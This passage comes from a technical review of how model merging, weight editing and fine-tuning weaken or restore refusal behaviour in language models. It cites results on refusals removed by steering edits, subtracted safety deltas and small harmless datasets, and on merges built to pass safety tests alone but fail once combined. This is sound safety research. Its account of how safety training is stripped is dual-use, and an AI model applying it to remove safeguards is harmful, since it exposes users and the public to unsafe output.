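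The geometry of the deltas helps explain this. If the parents' deltas are *A* and *B*, a weighted merge can only produce α*A* + β*B*, where α and β are numbers. Suppose *A* is (1, 0, 0), *B* is (0, 1, 0), and joint training produces (1, 1, 2). The closest merge is (1, 1, 0), because α and β can't change the third coordinate. This merge accounts for 2 of the 6 units of squared length in the joint delta, or 33%.

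The real figures were similar. The best combination of the parents captured 37% of the joint delta's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate weights for each part of the network raised these shares only to 40% and 33%.

The missing part found none of the secret words by itself, but gradually adding it to the best combination raised the score almost steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The ability therefore needs both parts.

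A low share of squared length doesn't prove that an ability is missing, since merges with the same limitation kept most of the classification skill. The direct tests are better evidence, but they cover only one such ability. If some safety behaviour also arises only when a model learns several things together, merging specialists might fail to produce it, even if every specialist works as intended.

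### Moving an instruct model back towards its base

Developers sometimes average an instruct model with its own base model. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, and moving part of the way back toward the base model can correct this. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) studied such merges. An equal mix of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.1% on a hard test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the instruct model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was half that of the instruct model.

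The effect on safety was much less favourable. In the table, a higher toxicity score means safer output, and the hazardous knowledge score is the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects.

| Share of instruct model | Gemma: toxicity safety | Gemma: hazardous knowledge | Gemma: follows instructions | Qwen2.5-7B: toxicity safety | Qwen2.5-7B: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
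| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4% | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5% | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5% | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2% | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1% | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The merged Gemma model that keeps 90% of the weight change from post-training retains 98% of the improvement in following instructions, but only 35% of the improvement in toxicity safety. The merged Qwen model loses all of its improvement in toxicity safety. This resembles the rapid loss of emergent misalignment under dilution, except that the behaviour lost here is desirable.

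Hazardous knowledge stays roughly flat, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that merging doesn't release dangerous abilities. But post-training had hardly reduced Gemma's score, so there was little for merging to release. Also, a model that can answer a dangerous question may still refuse to, and neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the base model is a "safety floor". They reason that merging the base and instruct models adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base, and they conclude that any such merge is at least as safe as the base alone.

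The first part of the argument is somewhat persuasive when the concern is deliberate misuse. A person who wants an unsafe model can use the public base, and Song and Zheng point out that subtracting a safety delta can also remove a model's alignment. Refusing to publish a merge would not remove these options. But the argument doesn't apply when a developer has released only the instruct version.

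The second part doesn't follow, because a merged model can be worse on a given behaviour than either of the models it combines. All nine Qwen merges that Hu and colleagues tested scored below the base model on toxicity, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. The differences are small and could be noise, but they don't support the claim of a guaranteed floor.

A merge with the same toxicity score as the base model could still be more dangerous, because a model that follows instructions better produces harmful output that is more useful to someone who asks for it. The Gemma base follows instructions 19.4% of the time, while the merge with a 0.9 share of the instruct model does so 76.2% of the time. Ordinary users would also expect the merge to be as safe as the instruct model it resembles, so the base is the wrong comparison for them. Hu and colleagues advise rigorous safety testing before anyone deploys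 such a merge.

### Combining several kinds of safety training

Merging can also combine models that were each trained for a good aim. A developer who wants an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless can mix the training data for these aims and train one model, or train a model for each aim and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, using preference tuning on two instruct models. They tested three ways of mixing the data, twelve existing merging methods, and their own merging method, RESM.

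RESM reshapes the deltas' main directions, giving less weight to changes it treats as noise. Yang and colleagues scored each method by its average relative improvement in the three qualities. On Llama-3-8B, RESM scored 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 3.4% and 1.5%, respectively.

The harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench, which measures safety on harmful requests, and OR-Bench, which measures whether the model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher is better on both. TSV-Merge has the highest overall gain of the existing merging methods.

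| Version | Llama-3: Salad-Bench | Llama-3: OR-Bench | Mistral: Salad-Bench | Mistral: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average of models | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| TSV-Merge | 89.4 | 67.8 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Llama-3's gain in harmlessness came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. On Salad-Bench, the two leading merging methods did slightly worse than both the original model and the best data mixture. The improvement is valuable because the original model refused far too much, but it isn't evidence that merging made the model safer against harmful requests. This improvement also accounts for more than three quarters of RESM's overall gain on Llama-3.

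The results on Mistral support merging more strongly, since RESM beat the best data mixture on both tests. Its honesty score still fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.5 on a test for invented facts. Training for harmlessness alone had lowered that score to 59.0, so merging reduced the conflict between honesty and harmlessness but did not remove it.

One safety skill can also survive the same merge much better than another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two models with equal weight.

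| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged model kept refusal but lost the ability to rate harm. The two deltas were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't pointing in opposite directions. But the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its delta was four to five times as large in every layer. TIES favours large changes, and it chose the refusal delta's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

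Differences in training set size don't fully explain the loss. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both models the same number of training examples, still no merge kept both the skill of rating harm and the skill of refusing. Harm ratings reached only 10.5% with the linear merge and 0.4% with TIES. DARE with TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so most of the merged models were probably failing to give a rating. They might still have represented a prompt's harmfulness internally, but this test doesn't measure that. Either way, a developer who needs the ratings can't assume that a model with a high refusal rate can still distinguish a mildly risky prompt from a dangerous one. The test covered only a small model and a single pair of skills, but it is a reason not to treat safety as one quantity.

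### What to test after a merge

A merged model needs its own safety tests, whatever its parent models scored. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), models can be built to pass safety tests individually but fail them once merged.

Plainly worded harmful requests are a necessary but weak test. One Gemma-2-9B merge in the study by Ma and colleagues answered only 2% of them, the lowest rate among six models, but answered 60% when the requests were reworded as jailbreaks. The unmerged model had answered 64% of the reworded requests, so merging did not cause the weakness. Running the same tests on the original instruct model therefore shows whether a failure is new or inherited, and whether changing the merge is likely to fix it.

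A developer also needs test questions from each parent's field. General questions can miss the narrow harm that remains after broad misalignment has faded, and a test of medical advice won't reveal a problem with financial advice. Choosing these questions is much harder if one parent's training data are unknown, which is a good reason not to merge models of uncertain origin.

The same set of tests should include harmless requests. Without them, a merge that refuses nearly everything would look safe, and an improvement like Llama-3's on OR-Bench would be easy to mistake for better resistance to harmful requests. Any other safety skill the model should have, such as rating harm, needs its own test.

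Inspecting the weights can't yet replace these tests. Ma and colleagues tried to detect unsafe parents by measuring how much of a delta lay along the directions that separate an instruct model from its uncensored version. The uncensored delta scored 99%, partly because it had defined the directions, while deltas for mathematics and programming scored about 0.1%. But a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning also scored 0.1%, although it answered 63% of harmful requests. Merging it into Qwen raised the harmful-response rate from 20% to 47%.

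Finally, the results apply only to the mixing weights that the developer tested. Replacing a tenth of Gemma's instruct weights with base weights lowered its toxicity safety score by 28 points and its instruction-following score by less than one point, so even a small adjustment calls for new safety tests.

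## Does a safety edit survive later fine-tuning?

Other developers often fine-tune a released model on their own data without knowing whether someone has edited its weights for safety. Fine-tuning can remove the behaviour that the edit produced while leaving the edit itself almost unchanged in the weights, so the edit and the behaviour need separate tests.

### An intact edit without its effect

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) permanently wrote steering directions into five instruct models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned all the weights in each model. They know of no earlier study of whether such edits last. One edit made the models refuse less, and another made their answers shorter. Reducing refusals is the opposite of what a safety developer wants, but it is a convenient test because refusals are easy to count.

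The edited models then went through two kinds of ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps on a general set of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ran for about 420 steps and rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

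| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back about two thirds of the lost refusals on average, and all of them in SOLAR. RLHF brought back almost none. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that RLHF itself preserves edits better. The supervised data contained written refusals for the model to copy. In RLHF the model learns from its own answers, and a model that hardly ever refuses gives the training few refusals to reward.

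The brevity edit mostly lasted. It cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after RLHF. The supervised data contained little that directly opposed short answers. Even so, SOLAR's answers went back to their original length, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

To see whether training had undone the edits themselves, Glass and colleagues compared each edit *E* with the later fine-tuning update *U*:

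share of the edit undone = −⟨*U*, *E*⟩ / ‖*E*‖².

This measure is 1 if the update exactly reverses the edit and 0 if the two are at right angles. It averaged 0.09% over 20 runs and never exceeded 0.79%. A second measure, of how much of their original strength the weights had regained along the steering direction, never reached 2%. Both stayed small even where the behaviour had returned completely.

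### How training gets around an edit

Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but in a pattern nearly orthogonal to the one that would have undone the edit.

A toy model suggests why. Suppose a behaviour's strength is the sum of 1,000 weights, and an edit lowers one of them by 3. Gradient descent raises every weight equally, because each has the same effect on the sum. The behaviour returns in full once each weight has risen by 0.003, when training has undone only 0.1% of the edit. Reversing the edit would also restore the behaviour, but the weights would have to move about 32 times as far in weight space.

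Real networks have many such alternatives because a single behaviour places few constraints on billions of weights. Glass and colleagues did not trace which weights produced the recovered refusals, or whether those refusals used old pathways or new ones. They suspect that the original steering direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour. If so, applying the same edit again would have little effect.

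Edits to a model's factual knowledge provide a stricter test. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed facts in several language models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions. In one version, they trained only the unedited layers. The edited weights stayed fixed, yet the models lost more of the edited facts than when every layer was trainable.

Some edits survived fine-tuning much better than others. With AlphaEdit, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits in Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. With another editing method, full fine-tuning of the older GPT-J reduced the success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. AlphaEdit places its changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the changes fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions without raising the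 training loss. If so, confining an edit to avoid side effects could also make it less durable.

Glass and colleagues did not test an edit that adds safety, such as the one Abu Shairah and colleagues used to strengthen refusals, so we can only infer how such an edit would fare under later fine-tuning. The weight change itself would probably last, because the toy argument applies whether an edit raises or lowers a behaviour. Whether the extra refusals last would depend on the later data. The brevity edit gives some reason for optimism, because it also strengthened something the model already did. But ordinary instruction data nearly always show the assistant doing what the user asks, and this can weaken even refusals learned in post-training.

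### Refusals lost to harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened the safety training of two chat models. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmful-response rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

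In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses after fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after further safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The last four columns give harmful-response rates after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 examples.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
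|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen + 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning did not prevent a later loss of safety. LoRA prevented most of the early loss, but much less of the loss from longer runs. Selecting the data carefully didn't help much either. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the three Llama versions still answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests.

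The training was fairly harsh. It made five passes through the data, with a higher learning rate and much smaller batches than in the 2023 experiment, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It also reduced the models' general ability. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, where random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen lost under five points after 100 examples, which is better evidence that refusals can disappear while general ability largely remains.

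### How easily the refusals return

In both model families, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to zero after a 100-example run. After a 5,000-example run, it took 50 safety examples. The repair restored little of the lost knowledge. The Llama model with 256 safety examples had dropped from 66.5% to 30.6% on MMLU in the longer run, and the safety repair raised its score by only about two points.

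Refusals could also return without any training. When Guo and colleagues started the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", that Llama model's harmful-response rate after the 100-example run fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, and the rate for the version with 10,000 safety examples fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models probably still represented which requests were harmful but had become less likely to begin a refusal.

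Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. They copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the damaged model at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the next token depends almost entirely on that activation, so copying it should transfer nearly the whole preference wherever the damage is.

The fast recovery may also have a superficial explanation, the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The emergent misalignment seemed to vanish after 40 safe examples, and it did not return when they trained the model on the harmful advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and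 the repaired model could be misaligned again.

A model trained on ten refusals might likewise learn little more than how to begin its answers. The knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues repeated after the repair would not show whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests. Until someone measures that, the result shows that refusing is easy to restore, but not that the model can again judge when to refuse.

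### The safety basin

Large random changes to a model's weights can weaken refusals less than a short fine-tuning run does. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four chat models in random directions and measured how many of 80 harmful requests each altered model failed to refuse. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Around every model they found a region, which they called a safety basin, where the harmful-response rate stayed about as low as in the original. The rate rose abruptly at the edge of this region. Scores on knowledge tests, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance from them.

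*AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. For random directions *d*₁ and *d*₂, the basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within fixed limits, for which

*S*(θ + α*d*₁ + β*d*₂) ≤ a chosen threshold,

where *S* is the harmful-response rate and θ the original weights. This is a different kind of basin from the one that makes averaging work, which depends on the loss.

Peng and colleagues also tracked where fine-tuning moved a model in this landscape. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples moved it out of the basin, and it then complied with 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and complied with 0.2%. They conclude that a fine-tuned model remains safe as long as it stays in the basin. This is true by definition, since the basin consists of the models that remain safe, and it doesn't explain why some training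 moves a model out of the basin and some doesn't.

The basin also depends on the system prompt. Peng and colleagues scored each model by the average safety margin around it, where 100 would mean no harmful responses. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21. A measurement with one system prompt therefore may not apply to a product that uses another.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation for the difference between random changes and training. For a small weight change Δ, they approximate the damage to a safety skill as

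½ Δᵀ*F*Δ.

The Fisher information matrix *F* measures how strongly changing the weights in each direction affects the model's probabilities for safe answers. Suppose only 100 directions matter much in a model with 8 billion weights. On average, a random change to the weights then has only one part in 80 million of its squared length in those directions, so it can be large and do almost no harm.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its loss, which can lead it into the sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. Suppose a model has a task weight *a* and a safety weight *s*, both starting at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −*a* − *as*. At first, changing *s* has no effect on the loss, so training moves only *a*. Once *a* is positive, raising *s* also lowers the loss, so training moves *s* too. After a short training time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *s* is about *t*²/2. The damage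 to safety grows with the square of *s*, and therefore with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so safety could appear to collapse suddenly.

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, but only for early training and under certain conditions. One condition is that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. They call the loss of safety inevitable, which is a stronger claim than such a conditional result can support. Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They found that a few directions dominate *F*, and that the overlap between an update and those directions mostly distinguished harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning, but did not clearly do so with LoRA.

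Researchers also disagree somewhat about the geometry. Springer and colleagues describe the loss around an aligned model as sharply curved in the sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the curvature for refusals about a hundred times smaller in most layers, and that the curvature rose again in the last layers during harmless fine-tuning. Some of this flattening is expected, because a model that already gives refusals a high probability has small gradients on them. Neither account requires weights that serve only safety, so both fit with the failure to find any.

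### Staying close to the starting model

If fine-tuning harms safety by moving the model too far in the wrong directions, a developer can try to limit the movement. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026; experiments first published in 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four narrow sets of harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security.

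Two of the defences penalize distance from the original model. The KL penalty adds λ*D* to the loss, where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's on the training data. LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

Persona-vector steering adds a direction for an "evil" character to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that training pushes the weights less toward that character. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a system prompt instructing the model to be malicious. The last two methods mix in ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

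| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random instruction data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected instruction data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

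The KL penalty removed more than nine tenths of the broad misalignment, while LDIFS had almost no effect. One possible reason is that the KL penalty weights changes in proportion to their effect on the output. For small changes, it has the same form as the damage formula of Springer and colleagues, with *F* measured on the fine-tuning data. LDIFS penalizes all changes in the activations equally, including many that hardly affect the answer. LDIFS may also have needed a different strength.

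But the KL penalty also halved the narrow harm, which suggests that the model learned less of everything. Zhou and Rodolà saw a similar pattern when they diluted a harmful adapter by merging. A developer who only wants a safe model would welcome the loss of narrow harm, but Kaczér and colleagues count it against the method because they use narrow harm as a sign of how well customers could still train a model for their own purposes.

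The KL penalty interfered more clearly with harmless tasks that contradict what the original model had learned. In one test, the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while training with the penalty reached 1% at most. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the original model had barely learned, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. Steering with the persona vector interfered with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 66% or lower with steering and 91% without it.

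Selected instruction data gave the best balance. Kaczér and colleagues scored ordinary question-and-answer pairs by how much less probable the answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. They removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent, and kept the remaining pairs with the largest gaps. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset being tested, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance what kind of harmful data will appear. Most scores in these comparisons come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

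A KL penalty can also reduce the transfer of hidden traits from a teacher model to its student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports this for traits passed through number lists and written reasoning, in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The penalty worked better than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers, and the student still learned most of what it was meant to learn. Applying the penalty early in training was more effective than applying it late, which makes sense if the first steps largely determine the direction in which the weights move, as they seem to for ordinary deltas.

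These methods protect the model only during the training run that uses them. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment appeared after very little further training without the KL penalty. A provider that allows fine-tuning only through its own service can apply the penalty every time, but someone who publishes the weights can't ensure that others apply it.

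### Giving up the shared start

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where later fine-tuning can make it available again. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, usually through further training of the same weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why that is hard with an experiment on small language models:

1. Pretrain one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model only on the English.
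2. Train the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on text in both languages.
3. Train a new network with random starting weights to copy the same probabilities.
4. Fine-tune both students on Korean and measure how quickly they learn it.

Both students matched the English-only model's behaviour almost perfectly. But the student that began as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. The first student's weights were still close to those of the bilingual model, even though its behaviour had changed.

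In practice, nobody has a perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to the original model and distilled the result into a new network. This also slowed relearning substantially, in some cases nearly to the rate of a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Relearning can only be slowed, not prevented, because any capable network can learn Korean from enough Korean text.

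Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights θ instead of discarding them:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise and β sets its scale. They then repaired the damaged copy by distilling from the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, with a milder setting and little distillation data, it made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by about five points.

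Subliminal learning suggests that this approach has a limit, though extending the finding from hidden preferences to removed knowledge is an inference. A lightly damaged copy still shares much of the teacher's starting weights, so training it to imitate the teacher may also restore what the unlearning left behind. That would help explain why small values of α gave less protection. Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that a student from a different base might have the same problem if that base closely imitates the teacher's. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer even between unrelated models, so random starting weights may not prevent all of it.

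A developer who distils a model into a network with random weights to make a removal last also cannot later transfer a safety repair from a related model, because the new network does not share the original's initialization.

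## Can lost safety be restored by editing weights?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, but the developer usually still has the safe parent model. Because the two models share a checkpoint, the developer can try to restore safety by arithmetic on the weights, using the parent or another related model. The main difficulty is keeping what the model learned during fine-tuning.

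A toy model with two weights shows the main options. The first weight produces refusals and the second produces skill at a task. Suppose the parent has the weights (2, 0) and a deliberately unsafe copy has the weights (0, 1). The safety delta, the parent minus this copy, is then (2, −1).

| Model | Refusal weight | Task weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe parent | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 3 |
| Halfway back to the parent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
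| Fine-tuned model plus half the safety delta | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned model plus half the delta's refusal part | 2 | 3 |

The last row is the ideal, but it works only if refusals and the task use separate weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation in real models.

### Going back towards the parent

The simplest repair averages the fine-tuned model with its parent:

(1 − λ) × parent + λ × fine-tuned model.

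In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this on instruct models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and tool use, and chose λ by performance on held-out task data, so the repair used no safety data.

Every fine-tuned model answered more harmful requests than its parent. Weight averaging often brought the harmful-response rate close to the parent's while keeping or improving task performance. Dropout and weight decay, two standard regularization methods, helped only a little. Averaging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that the Llama model had lost.

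In the toy model, moving the weights halfway back to the parent's loses as much skill as it can gain in safety. Real models can do better if the harm fades faster than the skill as the fine-tuning delta shrinks. Zhou and Rodolà saw this with emergent misalignment, which almost vanished at half strength. But when Ma and colleagues weakened an uncensored model's delta, the loss of refusals shrank roughly in proportion in Qwen and faster in Llama, so the tradeoff is better in some models than in others. Farn and colleagues also tested only plainly worded requests, and a model averaged with its parent inherits any weakness the parent has to jailbreaks.

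### Adding a safety delta

RESTA, which Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the fine-tuning delta at full strength and adds a second one:

1. Train a copy of the aligned model until it no longer refuses.
2. Subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's weights to get the safety delta.
3. Multiply this delta by a chosen strength and add it to the fine-tuned model.

The delta reverses everything that the unsafe training changed, including changes unrelated to safety. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this by keeping only the delta's largest entries. Their first stage subtracts the unsafe copy's delta, which is the same as adding a safety delta. On one set of harmful requests, the trimmed version lowered the harmful-response rate from 19.8% to 12.9% for Llama 2 and from 61.0% to 39.8% for Mistral. The untrimmed version raised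 both rates slightly, to 21.7% and 63.1%. These were ordinary chat models, so the test shows that trimming can matter but not how well it repairs a fine-tuned model. A second stage, which adds a steering vector while the model runs, lowered the rates further to 6.2% and 24.2%.

Some specialist models come straight from a base model and never had refusal training. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed MergeAlign:

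base + (specialist − base) + (instruct − base).

Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.40 in the instruct model and 0.80 in a specialist trained from the base. MergeAlign gives 1.20, which keeps both changes in full. Averaging the specialist with the instruct model gives 1.10, which keeps half of each.

The merged medical version of Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of 3,021 test prompts. Preference-tuning the specialist for safety instead gave unsafe rates of 18.5% with a LoRA adapter and 10.5% with full training. The merged model also scored higher than both on medical tests (61.3, against 59.8 and 58.6). Merging worked similarly well for a finance model and a Qwen programming model, but it made a Qwen mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Deleting a random half of the delta's entries before merging, as DARE does, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

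Thakkar and colleagues also tried Slerp, which blends the two complete models along a curve. The blend was about 10% worse on safety, which they attribute to interference from changing all the weights. The blend also keeps only part of the instruct model's change, which may be enough to explain the worse result.

Safe LoRA, published by Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues in 2024, subtracts an unaligned checkpoint from the aligned model to get an alignment delta, then projects parts of the fine-tune's LoRA update onto the directions of that delta. The projection restricts the axes along which the weights may move, but it doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe movement along them, so it can preserve damage. In the toy model, fine-tuning changed the weights by (−1, 3). Projecting that change onto the refusal axis leaves (−1, 0), which keeps the damage to refusal and removes the new skill.

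### Repairing selected layers or directions

*SafeMERGE* (2025) compares each layer's update with the alignment delta, much as Safe LoRA does, and repairs only the layers that match it least. It merges them with the corresponding layers of an adapter trained on safety data. In the main tests, it merged 28 to 34 layers of the LoRA adapters. After the repair, a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly higher than before, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original instruct model.

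Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, select directions within each layer instead:

1. Compute a safety delta δ from an unsafe copy, as in RESTA.
2. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with its own refusals, and record each layer's outputs.
3. Find the main directions of these outputs, and put enough of them into a matrix *U* to capture a chosen share of the variation.
4. Add *s* *UU*ᵀδ to the fine-tuned model, where *s* is the strength.

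Multiplying by *UU*ᵀ removes the part of the delta whose output lies outside the chosen directions. Zhou and colleagues choose the number of directions separately for each layer and can emphasize the leading ones.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training for two classification tasks, with some harmful material in the training data. Each cell gives the average harmful-response rate on three sets of requests, followed by task accuracy.

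| Model and task | After fine-tuning | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 74%, 91% | 4%, 92% | 3%, 92% |
| Llama, news topics | 78%, 86% | 29%, 69% | 0%, 85% |
| Qwen, Yahoo questions | 72%, 68% | 11%, 63% | 1%, 68% |
| Llama, Yahoo questions | 78%, 63% | 40%, 25% | 1%, 64% |

RESTA worked well for one Qwen model but badly for both Llama models, which lost much of their task skill with the full delta and still gave many harmful answers. The filtered delta avoided both problems.

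Another experiment suggests how much unrelated change a safety delta can contain. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusals on one set of jailbreak prompts from 81% to 92%. But its score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score for following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the filtered part of that delta to the original model raised refusals to the same 92% and left both scores about the same as before.

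Zhou and colleagues' results support the claim that part of the delta can improve refusals while barely lowering scores on these tests. That part could still overlap with weights used for other things, so the results don't establish their conclusion that the safety directions are separate from those for general ability.

### Modules made once and reused

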